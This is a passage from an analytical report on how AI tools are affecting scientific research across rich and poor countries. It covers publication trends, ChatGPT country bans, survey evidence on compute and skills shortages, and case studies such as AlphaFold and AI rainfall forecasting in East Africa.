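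The total number of papers provides a check. If half the researchers in a field used AI and published 72% more because of it, the field's output should jump by about 36%, assuming users and non-users had published equally before. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for such jumps in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Output in computer science and physics did grow faster after 2022. In mathematics, growth was strong in Asia and marginal elsewhere, but Asia's rise had begun well before ChatGPT. Health and life science papers jumped in 2023, especially in Asia, but the team thinks this was mostly a recovery from a 2022 slump caused by the pandemic.

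Bekkerman and colleagues also grouped papers from Africa, South America and Oceania together because there were so few. Their graphs would not show a large percentage rise in one small country.

### What the bans on ChatGPT reveal

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, so in principle these countries should show what happens without it. Bao and colleagues expected to find less AI-assisted writing in them if the restrictions worked.

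The study found higher chatbot use in countries where ChatGPT was blocked. By August 2023, its classifier flagged 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. For about the first ten weeks, when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public, use was about equal in blocked and permitted countries. The gap then appeared before the first major Chinese chatbot became widely available. To allow for differences in demand, the study also compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found higher use in the blocked ones.

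Scientists got around the restrictions by buying accounts and foreign phone numbers or using intermediary servers. The bans hardly reduced AI use, so they are weak evidence of how much researchers lose without it. More than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries were Chinese, but a scientist in Afghanistan may find these workarounds harder to afford. Italy also banned ChatGPT, but only for four weeks in spring 2023, too short to visibly affect papers that take months to write.

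### More papers or more knowledge

Whether additional papers add knowledge depends on what used to stop people from publishing. Suppose a hospital team in Hanoi has finished a sound study but can't write it up in publishable English. A chatbot that helps them write it adds a result that would otherwise have gone unpublished. If the team instead uses the chatbot to turn one study into three thin papers, knowledge does not increase, but the number of papers rises in both cases.

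In the social science study, AI users' articles appeared in journals that ranked about 1% higher on average, but this gain disappeared under a stricter definition of a user. In 2025, the gain in journal rank was 2.3% for researchers in countries with languages distant from English, while those in native English-speaking countries had no clear gain. The additional papers therefore did not appear in noticeably worse journals than the earlier ones. Bao and colleagues found that AI-assisted preprints in biology and medicine attracted slightly more readers, but AI-assisted preprints in these and other fields did not receive more citations or reach better journals. They suggest that this is because places in top journals are limited.

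AI has also made good prose less useful as a sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that preprints with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed outlet if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they did. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on the writing may pay more attention to an author's reputation and university. That would hurt good researchers at unknown universities, who are among those most likely to benefit from AI writing help.

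Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, describe a simulation in which early users of AI gain at first, but as submissions grow, acceptance rates fall for everyone and junior staff at less prestigious institutions lose the most. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how journals and authors behave.

Weak or careless papers also take up reviewers' time. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. Only about 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose the use of a language model. Authors have a reason not to disclose it, because readers rate the same kind of work lower when they know AI helped.

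AI-assisted papers are also more common where competition is already greatest. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) examined 1.1 million papers and estimated more AI-modified text in crowded research areas and among first authors who post preprints often.

Even the gain in English may have a drawback. In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) compared the titles and abstracts of 5.65 million articles with those of purely American papers from the same field and year. After 2022, AI-assisted papers from non-English-speaking countries moved closer to the American style than papers without signs of AI did. The change was greatest in lower-impact journals and for teams that had no foreign co-authors and came from countries whose languages are far from English. The researchers leave open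 whether this shows that more people can now take part or that everyone depends more on a single style. Wider participation is likely to matter more to a researcher whose papers used to come back with complaints about the English.

Assistants may also help researchers find things to read. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visitors who then reached preprints through Bing with those who came through Google. The Bing visitors opened books 26% more often, and the papers they opened were newer and less cited. Researchers in small departments have few colleagues who can tell them what to read, so a search tool that finds obscure work could help them more than it helps someone at a large university. Kusumegi and colleagues did not separate users by country.

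### Why national usage figures are a poor guide

Data on whole populations suggest that AI use is much less equal between countries. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the American company Anthropic. They divided each country's share of the conversations by its share of the world's working-age population, so that 1 means average use. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. On average, a working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as one in Nigeria.

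These figures cover only conversations on one company's website and apps. A country whose people prefer ChatGPT or a Chinese model would score low even if they used AI heavily. Worldwide, about 7% of conversations involved scientific tasks and 36% involved coding, which made up more than half of conversations in India.

Much of this use has nothing to do with research. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) studied 54,841 regular users of Microsoft's free chatbot in 227 countries and territories between April and September 2024. Schoolwork and university assignments were the most common purpose in two-thirds of the countries, and their share tended to be larger in poorer countries. Leisure was more common in richer countries. The study included up to 250 users from each country, so it does not show how many people used the chatbot.

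Researchers are a tiny part of any population. Sub-Saharan Africa has very roughly 100 per million people, so even if all of them used Claude every day, Nigeria's score for Claude use would hardly change. Researchers are also more likely than other people in their country to have an internet connection, good English and a reason to pay. China is the clearest example of how national access can mislead about researchers' use. OpenAI blocks ChatGPT there, but Chinese preprints still showed more signs of ChatGPT use than preprints from countries where it was legal.

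The national figures may still help predict future use in research. Students who use a chatbot for assignments may be quicker to use one for research, and a country with few users has fewer people who can teach others. In Asia and Africa, Daepp and Slaughter found far more conversations in English than the number of English speakers would suggest, especially where the chatbot handled local languages badly. Poor handling of local languages is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to analyse interviews in one of them, though a minor one for a scientist writing for an international journal.

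### Whether access will last

Free versions of the main chatbots can correct a paper's English, which probably explains why AI-assisted writing spread so quickly among people with little money. Paid versions offer better models and allow more use. The usual price of a standard subscription has long been $20 a month, or $240 a year. That is about half of average annual income in Malawi, 12% in Kenya and 0.5% in the United Kingdom. A year's subscription would take only 5% of a $5,000 grant, but many researchers have no grant. Some companies have also sold more powerful plans for about ten times as much.

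Feng and colleagues warn that if better tools save a lot of time, researchers who can afford them will submit more papers and build up a lead. The studies of writing have not found this so far, but they mostly cover a period when free tools were nearly as good at editing as paid ones.

Only a few of the poorest countries are shut out completely. Surfshark, which sells software for getting around such blocks, counts nearly 240 countries and territories where Google's Gemini is available. The exceptions include China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, Syria, Afghanistan and North Korea. Governments sometimes block chatbots too, as Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines did with Grok for several weeks because of sexual deepfakes. In July 2024, OpenAI tightened enforcement against users in unsupported countries after detecting traffic from China.

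Access to the most capable models became less certain in 2026. According to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis while only selected users could access it.

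The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, so its direct effect on research abroad was probably small. Researchers could still edit manuscripts with older models or those of other companies. The withdrawal would have been more disruptive for a team halfway through classifying thousands of documents with one of the withdrawn models. Two models rarely classify the same documents identically, so the team would have had to wait or start again with another model.

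The workarounds that Chinese scientists used, bought accounts and foreign phone numbers, would not have helped either, because they work only while the company offers the model somewhere. Researchers who had downloaded an open-weight model would have kept it, whatever the US government decided.

The effect of such restrictions depends on the task. Kusumegi and colleagues measured gains from chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, which are far weaker than today's, so a researcher who loses the newest model can still get most of the help with English from an older one. The loss matters more when an assistant plans an analysis, writes the code and checks the results, because a weaker model makes more mistakes and a researcher working alone may not notice them. Researchers who most need an assistant to replace missing colleagues would therefore lose the most if only selected users had access to the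 best models.

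## What researchers say holds them back

Publication counts can't show which projects researchers gave up, or why. Several organisations have asked researchers directly, and the answers conflict. AI researchers in the United States complain more about a shortage of skilled colleagues and data than about computing power. But according to a widely repeated figure, 95% of Africa's AI specialists lack the computing power they need. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who answered and how the questions were worded.

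### Skilled people and data in the United States

Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest survey of this kind, reported in *Resource Democratization*. They collected addresses for about 27,000 people at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and for 3,900 people in AI jobs at companies. Only 533 people, under 2% of the list, answered, mostly in June 2022, and 123 of them did not finish. Of those who finished, 67% worked at universities, 29% at companies and 3% in government.

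The team asked each person about the project that had contributed most to their field, and 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. About half said that if their current budget doubled, they would first hire researchers or programmers. A fifth would first buy computing power, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

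Respondents had also turned down or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. In the previous two years, 43% had never turned down a project for lack of compute. But 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason, so a shortage of compute seems to change projects more often than it stops them.

University and company researchers reported similar GPU hours for their largest projects, although academics may have been using older chips, and the two groups were about equally worried about future access. But academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it.

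The exception was people who already used a lot of compute. The more GPU hours their largest project had taken, the more they worried about having enough in future, and academics with very large projects worried most. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers who choose compute-heavy work may also be the first to take up any extra computing power a government offers, which would widen the gap between heavy and light users.

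Usage of shared American computers is consistent with that concern. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

The answers predate ChatGPT and the rapid growth of large language models, so compute may matter more to American researchers now. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) cites a survey in which 66% of scientists rated their satisfaction with their computing three out of five or lower, and only 10% had state-of-the-art hardware. These figures show that many academics want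 better machines, which is consistent with Gelles and colleagues' findings because a researcher can be unhappy with the computers and still need a good engineer more.

The American researchers' answers may not apply to poorer countries. Where salaries are low but GPU time is expensive, researchers might name compute as their main constraint, though a shortage of experienced colleagues would make them more likely to name people instead.

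### Where Africa's 5% comes from

The 5% figure, which TechCabal also gave, appears in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, a guest post on the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) website. In it, Tsado and Lee (2024) analysed 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network best known for its data-science competitions. Lee founded Zindi, and Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes AI in Africa.

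They divided the members by the kind of access they had:

- 1%, or about 110 people, had GPUs on their own premises and could use them as much as they liked if they paid for electricity.
- 4%, or about 440 people, paid for GPUs in the cloud, typically with donated credits or venture capital. Most of them could afford only about $1,000 a month.
- 95%, or about 10,450 people, used ordinary laptops without GPUs or the free version of Google Colab, which limits how much computing each person can have.

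Tsado and Lee write that $1,000 a month pays for roughly two hours a day on an A100 chip. That is about $17 an hour, but one GPU rents for around $2, so they may have had in mind a server with several chips. At $2 an hour, $1,000 would buy 500 GPU hours a month, and the bean-disease model in Arusha needed only six. Many people in the 4% could therefore do a good deal of AI-based research if they adapted existing models.

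Some of the 95% could also do their research without better equipment. The developers of the cacao app used Colab for part of their training, and a laptop is enough to send documents to a commercial language model. Tsado and Lee measured what equipment people had but did not report how many had a project that needed more, so the title's claim about the compute that Africa's talent "needs" goes further than their data.

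The network also differs from Africa's research community. People who enter data-science competitions include students and job-seekers, who may have worse equipment than a university laboratory has. Entrants are also more technical than most epidemiologists or agronomists, who might not yet need a GPU. The 5% could therefore be higher or lower among researchers.

Later writers have dropped these qualifications. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites the UNDP for the statement that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* applies the figure to Africa's "AI research community". It also reports that African researchers wait six days between versions of a model, compared with 30 minutes in the G7 countries. Tsado and Lee wrote that Africans "may have to wait up to six days", and compared them with start-ups and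 innovators in the G7, not with university researchers. They do not explain how they measured either time.

### Surveys in Africa and South Asia

In March and April 2026, the Science for Africa Foundation in Nairobi surveyed institutions about their scientific computing. The survey received 118 submissions from 28 countries, and *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* (Korir, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) uses the 67 that were complete and consistent enough. Each institution rated itself from 0 to 3 on items such as hardware, software, connectivity, energy and funding. The average score was 1.20, or 40.1% of the maximum.

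The weakest areas were GPUs, ordinary computing capacity, software and connectivity. Institutions described import restrictions, high prices and administrative delays when buying hardware, and many had nobody with experience running a GPU cluster. The low connectivity scores surprised the team, because African research networks have invested heavily in fast links. Korir and colleagues think the cause is often inside the institution, where old wiring, firewalls or bandwidth rules slow the connection. They conclude that the problem is more than a lack of hardware, since extra machines add little where software and support are poor.

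The 40.1% average depends partly on the scoring, which gave the most weight to ordinary computing and GPUs. The weighting does not affect the ranking of weak areas, because the team scored each area separately. The foundation recruited respondents through its mailing lists, associated institutions and LinkedIn, and most worked on health or climate. Institutions with no interest in scientific computing had little reason to reply, and weak ones may have been more likely to send an incomplete form, so the true average for the continent could be lower.

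Individual researchers in Nigeria gave similarly mixed answers. *Doing Science in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Bioinformatics Outreach Nigeria, a volunteer group that teaches people to analyse biological data by computer, surveyed 212 people. Half called their work very difficult, and another third called it somewhat difficult. The main obstacles to using bioinformatics tools were lack of training or knowledge (24.5%) and lack of resources or equipment (23.1%), a difference of three people if all 212 answered. The respondents belonged to a community that people join to get training, so they were probably more likely than others to name lack of training.

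*Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* is a 2025 survey of students and professionals in Ghana, Namibia, Rwanda, Kenya and Zambia about access to AI courses and events. About half said that fees or the price of materials made courses difficult to join, and over a third cited unreliable or expensive internet. These obstacles arise earlier than the ones Korir and colleagues studied, because people who can't afford a course are unlikely to reach the point of needing a GPU.

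For *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (2026), Sultana, Samad and colleagues interviewed 25 students, nine university teachers and 25 people in the computing industry, and examined 35 university programmes. They found outdated courses, little training for teaching staff and too little access to powerful computers. They chose interviewees for their range of experience, not to represent the country. The universities were among the country's most prominent, so conditions elsewhere are probably worse. Teachers with little training in AI can't easily teach it, which partly perpetuates Bangladesh's shortage of skills.

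*Trusting AI to increase productivity?* (2026) reports that the cost of subscriptions was the most common barrier to accessing AI tools among its 36 respondents. One of the three respondents who were born and worked in the Global South faced some restriction on access, compared with 11 of the 22 who were born and worked outside it. The Global South group is too small to show that researchers in poorer countries have better access.

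### Who uses AI tools

Publishers run much larger surveys. In August and September 2025, 3,234 active researchers in 113 countries answered an online questionnaire after Elsevier invited them by email. Elsevier's full report weights the answers by geography to make them more representative. According to *Researcher of the Future* (2025), 58% used AI tools in their work, up from 37% in 2024, but only 27% felt they had adequate training. Verses (2025) reports in *Shaping the Researcher of the Future* that 45% felt undertrained, so the remaining 28% were presumably neutral or unsure.

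Researchers in Asia Pacific and South America use AI for work more than those in Europe and North America, according to an online summary of *Researcher of the Future*, so money and equipment alone do not determine who uses these tools. Use is highest in China, at 69%. In Asia Pacific, 70% of researchers said AI saved them time, compared with 39% in Europe. South America's lead comes mostly from middle-income countries, although Asia Pacific's comes partly from rich ones such as Japan and Australia. The South American result is also rare survey evidence on Latin American researchers.

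*Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers* (2025), the publisher's press release, compares attitudes in three countries:

| Researchers who think AI tools | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give them more choice | 68% | 29% | 26% |
| Empower them | 64% | 25% | 24% |
| Can save research time | 79% | 54% | 57% |
| Can improve the quality of work | 60% | 22% | 17% |
| Can speed up discovery | 49% | 30% | 26% |

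Chinese researchers may be getting more out of AI, or may be more inclined to agree with positive statements in questionnaires. The differences in use are smaller than the differences in enthusiasm. In a survey by Wiley, another large publisher, 59% of researchers in China used AI, compared with 57% in Germany and 44% in the rest of the world, according to NISO's *Wiley study identifies emerging AI research applications* (2025). Over 60% of researchers worldwide named a lack of guidelines and training as a barrier, and Wiley described the barriers as consistent across regions. But the survey's "rest of the world" category combines the United States with every poor country in the sample, which would hide any difference between them.

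Elsevier's survey averaged about 29 respondents per country, too few to describe most countries separately. Its regions are also broad, with "Middle East and Africa" including both Saudi Arabia and Malawi, so a finding for the region may not describe either country well.

The same survey contains indirect evidence about funding. In the Middle East and Africa, 51% of researchers would consider moving abroad, compared with 21% in Asia Pacific, and about half of all those considering a move gave more research funding as a reason. Expectations of future funding show the opposite pattern, with only 9% of American researchers expecting funding in their field to rise, compared with 44% in China. These figures measure expected change rather than current funding, so a well-funded American who fears cuts looks more pessimistic than someone with a tiny budget that is about to grow.

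### What a study of two rich countries leaves out

The most detailed recent evidence on how AI affects researchers comes from *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists it surveyed saved nearly seven hours a week on average by using AI and put most of that time back into research. All 637 were in the United States or the United Kingdom, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026).

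Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the team recruited respondents through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. About 47% used AI intensively, 31% frequently, and 7% rarely or never. Elsevier's figure for use at work, 58%, is much lower, though it is from a year earlier and covers many more countries.

The survey therefore does not show whether a scientist in Peru or Pakistan would also save seven hours, or whether she would spend them on research or teaching.

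About 44% of the American and British scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A laboratory with little money for materials would probably reach that point sooner, but nobody can confirm that from this sample.

The study's other data cover more countries. Codreanu and colleagues analysed about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and found that scientific use was geographically concentrated and rose with the size of a country's scientific workforce. Part of the concentration therefore reflects where scientists live. Usage records also leave out people who wanted to use AI but could not.

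### Why the answers conflict

Researchers adjust their plans to the equipment they have. One respondent told Gelles and colleagues, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". That person would truthfully report losing few projects to a shortage of compute.

Suppose two universities each have 100 AI researchers. At the well-equipped one, 60 try compute-heavy projects and 15 have to drop one for lack of compute. At the poorly equipped one, only ten try, and eight have to drop theirs. In a survey, 15% of researchers at the first university would report losing a project to a shortage of compute, compared with 8% at the second, so the shortage would look worse at the first. But among those who tried, 25% at the first had to drop a project, compared with 80% at the second, where most researchers had stopped trying. Survey designers can avoid this mistake by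 asking researchers what they would work on if computing were free.

Surveys also reach only researchers who are already active. They miss those who left the field, emigrated or never got started, who are the people most affected by a shortage. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) is an extreme example. It studied 1,819 scientists enrolled in an OpenAI plan for academic researchers, so its sample could not include anyone whose university blocks ChatGPT. Of those who answered its survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

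Estimates of AI use depend on what counts as use. In Elsevier's survey, 84% of researchers had used AI tools for work or other purposes, while 58% used them for work. The most common uses were finding and summarising research (61%) and reviewing the literature (51%), and 38% used AI to analyse data. Most AI users relied mainly on ChatGPT.

*AI Integration in social science research* surveyed 25 members of a University of Cape Town research centre in mid-2025. All but one used AI tools: 23 used ChatGPT, 12 used the writing aid Grammarly, and ten used the literature-search tool Elicit. None of these three tools requires the researcher to have a GPU.

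AI-based papers are still a small minority of publications, so South American researchers can be ahead in using chatbots while publishing few such papers. Surveys of tool use mostly measure access to cheap assistants, while the Zindi figures measure access to expensive GPUs.

The same researchers can rank their needs differently depending on how the question is asked. When Gelles and colleagues asked how they would spend a bigger budget, hiring came far ahead of compute. When asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 chose compute, 238 chose data and 148 chose technical staff. Researchers may prefer to hire their own people and have the government supply the machines. A development agency would pay salaries if it relied only on the first question and buy GPUs if it relied only on the second.

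Getting comparable answers would require asking researchers in rich and poor countries the same questions, including researchers who don't use AI. The British government has begun this work at home. According to RAND's *AI in research*, the government's strategy for AI in science includes a national survey of how researchers use AI and what hinders them, and the survey is due to be repeated.

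## Cases of free tools and of compute-heavy research

Surveys record what researchers think they lack. Following a tool from its maker to its users shows more closely which inputs the users received, which they still lacked and who published the results. Three of the cases here are tools that are free or cheap to run, and the fourth is a search by about 950 AI agents. Organisations mostly publicise projects that worked, so these cases show what is possible but not how often it happens.

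### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does or to design a drug that fits it, and finding one shape by experiment often took a year or more. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put the first predictions online in July 2021. By July 2022 they had published more than 200 million. A researcher in Lilongwe can look up a malaria protein there without a GPU, because DeepMind has already paid to produce the predictions and copying them costs almost nothing.

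*AlphaFold*, Google DeepMind's review of the system's first five years (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), counts over 3 million users in more than 190 countries, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries. Those countries have about 83% of the world's people but only about a third of the users, so high-income countries have about ten times as many users per inhabitant. The million includes users in China, India and Brazil, who may make up most of it. The review's example of wider access is two Turkish undergraduates who taught themselves structural biology from online tutorials and have published 15 papers.

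Publications are less evenly spread across countries than users are. From 2019 to 2025, researchers published about 29,000 life science papers that name AlphaFold or cite one of its main papers. The table divides credit for joint papers between countries.

| Country | AlphaFold-related papers | Per 1,000 life science papers |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,832 | 16 |
| United States | 7,929 | 13 |
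| Argentina | 107 | 12 |
| China | 4,430 | 7 |
| India | 854 | 6 |
| South Africa | 57 | 6 |
| Brazil | 221 | 4 |
| Egypt | 55 | 2 |
| Indonesia | 38 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 14 | 1 |

The United States and China together account for more than 40% of AlphaFold papers. Africa has about 200, fewer than Denmark, and over half of those come from South Africa and Egypt. The typical low-income country published its first AlphaFold paper about 21 months later than the typical high-income country.

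AI-based research in general is most prevalent in the belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria, but the last column shows that Indonesia, Egypt and Algeria each have fewer than three AlphaFold papers per 1,000. The mix of fields may be part of the reason, since a country whose life scientists mostly study crops or hospital infections has less use for protein structures. Argentina's rate is close to that of the United States, so a middle-income country can adopt the tool about as readily as a rich one, presumably where it already has biologists who work on proteins.

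Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption*, attribute the low uptake in poorer countries to shortages of computing power, reliable electricity, bandwidth and trained staff. The team includes DeepMind employees and researchers in Uganda, Mali, Bangladesh and Argentina. It also calls for training in local languages and on local research questions, and reports that one-off workshops rarely produce lasting expertise. Its evidence, drawn from earlier assessments of training programmes and discussions at a summit of educators, cannot show which shortage matters most.

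Access to computing power is probably less of a problem for simple uses. A biologist who wants the shape of one known protein needs only a web page, and DeepMind's free AlphaFold Server runs new predictions for non-commercial researchers. Researchers who want to test thousands of protein pairs or change the method itself need GPUs. Power cuts and slow connections affect both groups, and *Doing Science in the Age of AI* describes how they interrupt bioinformatics work in Nigeria.

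DeepMind could not supply the laboratories needed to test its predictions. A predicted shape may suggest that a compound would block a parasite's protein, but a team still has to make the protein, purify it, test the two together and then try the compound on living parasites. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, find that the rate at which laboratories determine structures themselves has hardly changed, which suggests that predictions have not replaced experiments.

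Many of the researchers who run these experiments now also use AlphaFold. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) links 20.5% of the new experimental structures from 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold 2. The share was 38.7% for structures found by cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins with machines that can cost millions of dollars. Predictions and experiments are therefore complements, and the free predictions are most useful to laboratories that can already run the expensive experiments.

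Hassabis and colleagues cite an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel structures. The total number of novel structures submitted by all researchers could still stay flat, for instance if the most active laboratories adopted the tool first.

In a finding that favours poorer countries, Hill and Stein estimate that after AlphaFold, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. AlphaFold seems to be an exception, because AI-based papers generally cover a narrower range of topics than other papers.

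Sun and colleagues explain the exception with a ratio, the chance that a project succeeds with AI divided by its chance without. If AI raises the chance from 80% to 88% for a well-studied protein and from 10% to 30% for an obscure one, the ratios are 1.1 and 3, and the obscure protein becomes more attractive to study than it was. An AI that helped mainly where data were plentiful would push researchers towards well-studied proteins instead. Many proteins of tropical parasites are obscure, so the scientists who study them should benefit. However, Hill and Stein have found no sign so far that early drug development has moved towards the newly visible proteins.

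Training in a free tool can also prepare researchers to leave their countries. *Leveraging AlphaFold for innovation and sustainable health research in Africa* (Nji, Cramer and colleagues, 2025) describes an AlphaFold workshop run by BioStruct-Africa, a non-profit that trains structural biologists. Nearly all of the 20 participants, chosen from over 100 applicants, found the tool highly relevant to their research. A large majority also wanted to move to the Global North for an extended period, and half had already taken steps to do so. They cited poor research infrastructure, too little funding and few chances for practical training.

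The twenty people won their places in a competition and are probably more mobile than most young biologists, so the proportions do not apply to African scientists generally. Nji, who co-founded the organisation, is still optimistic and argues in *AlphaFold can help African researchers to do cutting-edge structural biology* (2026) that the tool reduces the need for expensive equipment. Nji also reports that the organisation trained 100 people in 2025.

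### Rainfall forecasts on a laptop

Conventional weather forecasts come from simulating the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its simulation about 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, so that forecasters can judge how likely a storm is. Many weather services in East Africa lack the computers to run such a set of simulations two weeks ahead with their own regional models.

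The weather services of Kenya and Ethiopia instead use a neural network that corrects the European forecasts. Cooper, Nath and colleagues trained it to bring those forecasts closer to satellite-based rainfall measurements (*Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa*, 2025). The network runs on laptops, and a standard desktop computer can produce 1,000 possible rainfall maps in one forecast cycle. The World Food Programme, a United Nations agency and a partner in the project, reports in *Strengthening Early Warning Systems for Anticipatory Action* (2025) that a set of 50 forecasts takes 40 minutes, while a single forecast used to take three hours.

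Cooper and colleagues measured accuracy with a score that compares the predicted probabilities with the rain that fell. The score squares the error in the probability at each possible amount of rain and adds up the results, so lower scores are better. Suppose a town has an even chance of 10 mm of rain or none. A definite forecast of 0 mm scores 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, an average of 5. A forecast that gives each outcome a 50% chance scores 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 either way. Forecasters therefore get better scores by giving realistic odds.

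The benchmark was a forecast based only on the usual rainfall for the place and season. On average across the region, the uncorrected European forecasts became worse than this benchmark in less than a day for six-hour totals and in two to three days for daily totals. The corrected forecasts stayed better than the benchmark for all seven days tested. They improved little in northern Somalia and the deserts further north. A purely statistical correction scored about as well but could not produce maps of individual possible storms, which the Kenyan and Ethiopian forecasters considered important.

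Nearly everything except the forecasters came from abroad. The project used European forecasts, a rainfall dataset from the American and Japanese space agencies, money from Google's charitable arm, donated cloud credits, and training from Oxford. The services already depended on foreign inputs, since their own regional models start from an American global forecast. They now get more from imported inputs, but the new system would stop working if they lost the European data.

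Local measurements are still scarce. Cooper and colleagues suspect that the satellite data are wrong over the swamps of South Sudan, and checking this would take rain gauges on the ground. Uganda has begun to digitise paper weather records that go back to the 1940s, according to *Can Artificial Intelligence Transform Climate Forecasting and Early Warning in Eastern Africa?* (Machio, 2026), an article from the regional climate centre in Nairobi. Machio also reports that the national services are still testing the network and have not fully adopted it. Cooper and colleagues call it "in routine daily use", which may mean that forecasters consult it every day but do not yet rely on it.

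The paper has 24 authors, and the first seven work at Oxford. Thirteen others work for the Kenyan or Ethiopian weather service or the centre in Nairobi. Counting by first author would make the paper British, and counting by last author would make it Italian, because the last author works at WFP's headquarters in Rome. Dividing credit equally among all the authors would give more than half of it to Kenya and Ethiopia.

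Other AI models replace the physical simulation. They take a lot of compute to train but little to run, so African researchers can test them without having built them. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow et al., 2026) compares three such models with ECMWF's simulation over Africa, after correcting all four in the same way. Six of the eight authors belong to AfriClimate AI, a group in South Africa. The AI models were about 5% better at the median. They did best in wet regions and worse than the simulation in dry highlands, where its finer grid captures the effect of mountains on rain. The developers had fine-tuned the AI models on data from some of the test years, which may slightly inflate the models' results.

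Nath and colleagues call compute and observations "complements rather than substitutes". An AI forecast must still start from measurements of current weather, and when measurements are missing, its accuracy falls at least as steeply as a physical model's. Africa's network of rain gauges is sparse and shrinking.

MET Norway's *Successful completion of the AI for EW4All Pilot Project in Malawi* describes how the Norwegian weather service, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and Malawi's weather service adapted a Norwegian AI model to Malawi between April and October 2025. Mtilatila's slides, *AI for EW4All in Malawi*, list the Norwegian service's cloud computers as a place to run the model. In July 2026, Malawi was still checking the results against conventional forecasts, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* (2026).

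In Malawi, measuring the weather costs far more than running the AI that predicts it. An international fund is spending $3.8 million to repair four ground stations there and install the country's first upper-atmosphere station in 15 years. At $2 an hour, the same money would buy 1.9 million GPU hours, more than seven times what the language model EngGPT2 needed.

Forecasts can also do a lot of good without adding to a country's research. India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts to 38 million farmers in the 2025 monsoon season, with help from a University of Chicago team.

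### Open-weight models on a university's own machines

UNCTAD (2026), the United Nations body for trade and development, cites an estimate that about 55% of available AI models had public parameters in April 2025. A university that downloads one needs a machine with at least enough memory to hold its parameters, which usually take up two bytes each. Users can compress a model to about half a byte per parameter, but this makes it somewhat less accurate.

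| Size of model | Memory at two bytes per parameter | Memory at half a byte | Hardware for the compressed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | A good laptop or one older GPU |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | One A100 or H100 with 80 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | A server with eight H100s |

These are minimum figures, since a model also needs working memory for the text it processes. GSMA puts the price of Nvidia's most powerful chips at $40,000 each, so the eight in the last row would cost $320,000, more than the Lacuna Fund's whole grant for African crop-disease data. Renting all eight for 100 hours at $2 per chip per hour would cost $1,600. Buying makes sense only for a group that would keep the server busy for years or whose data must stay on site.

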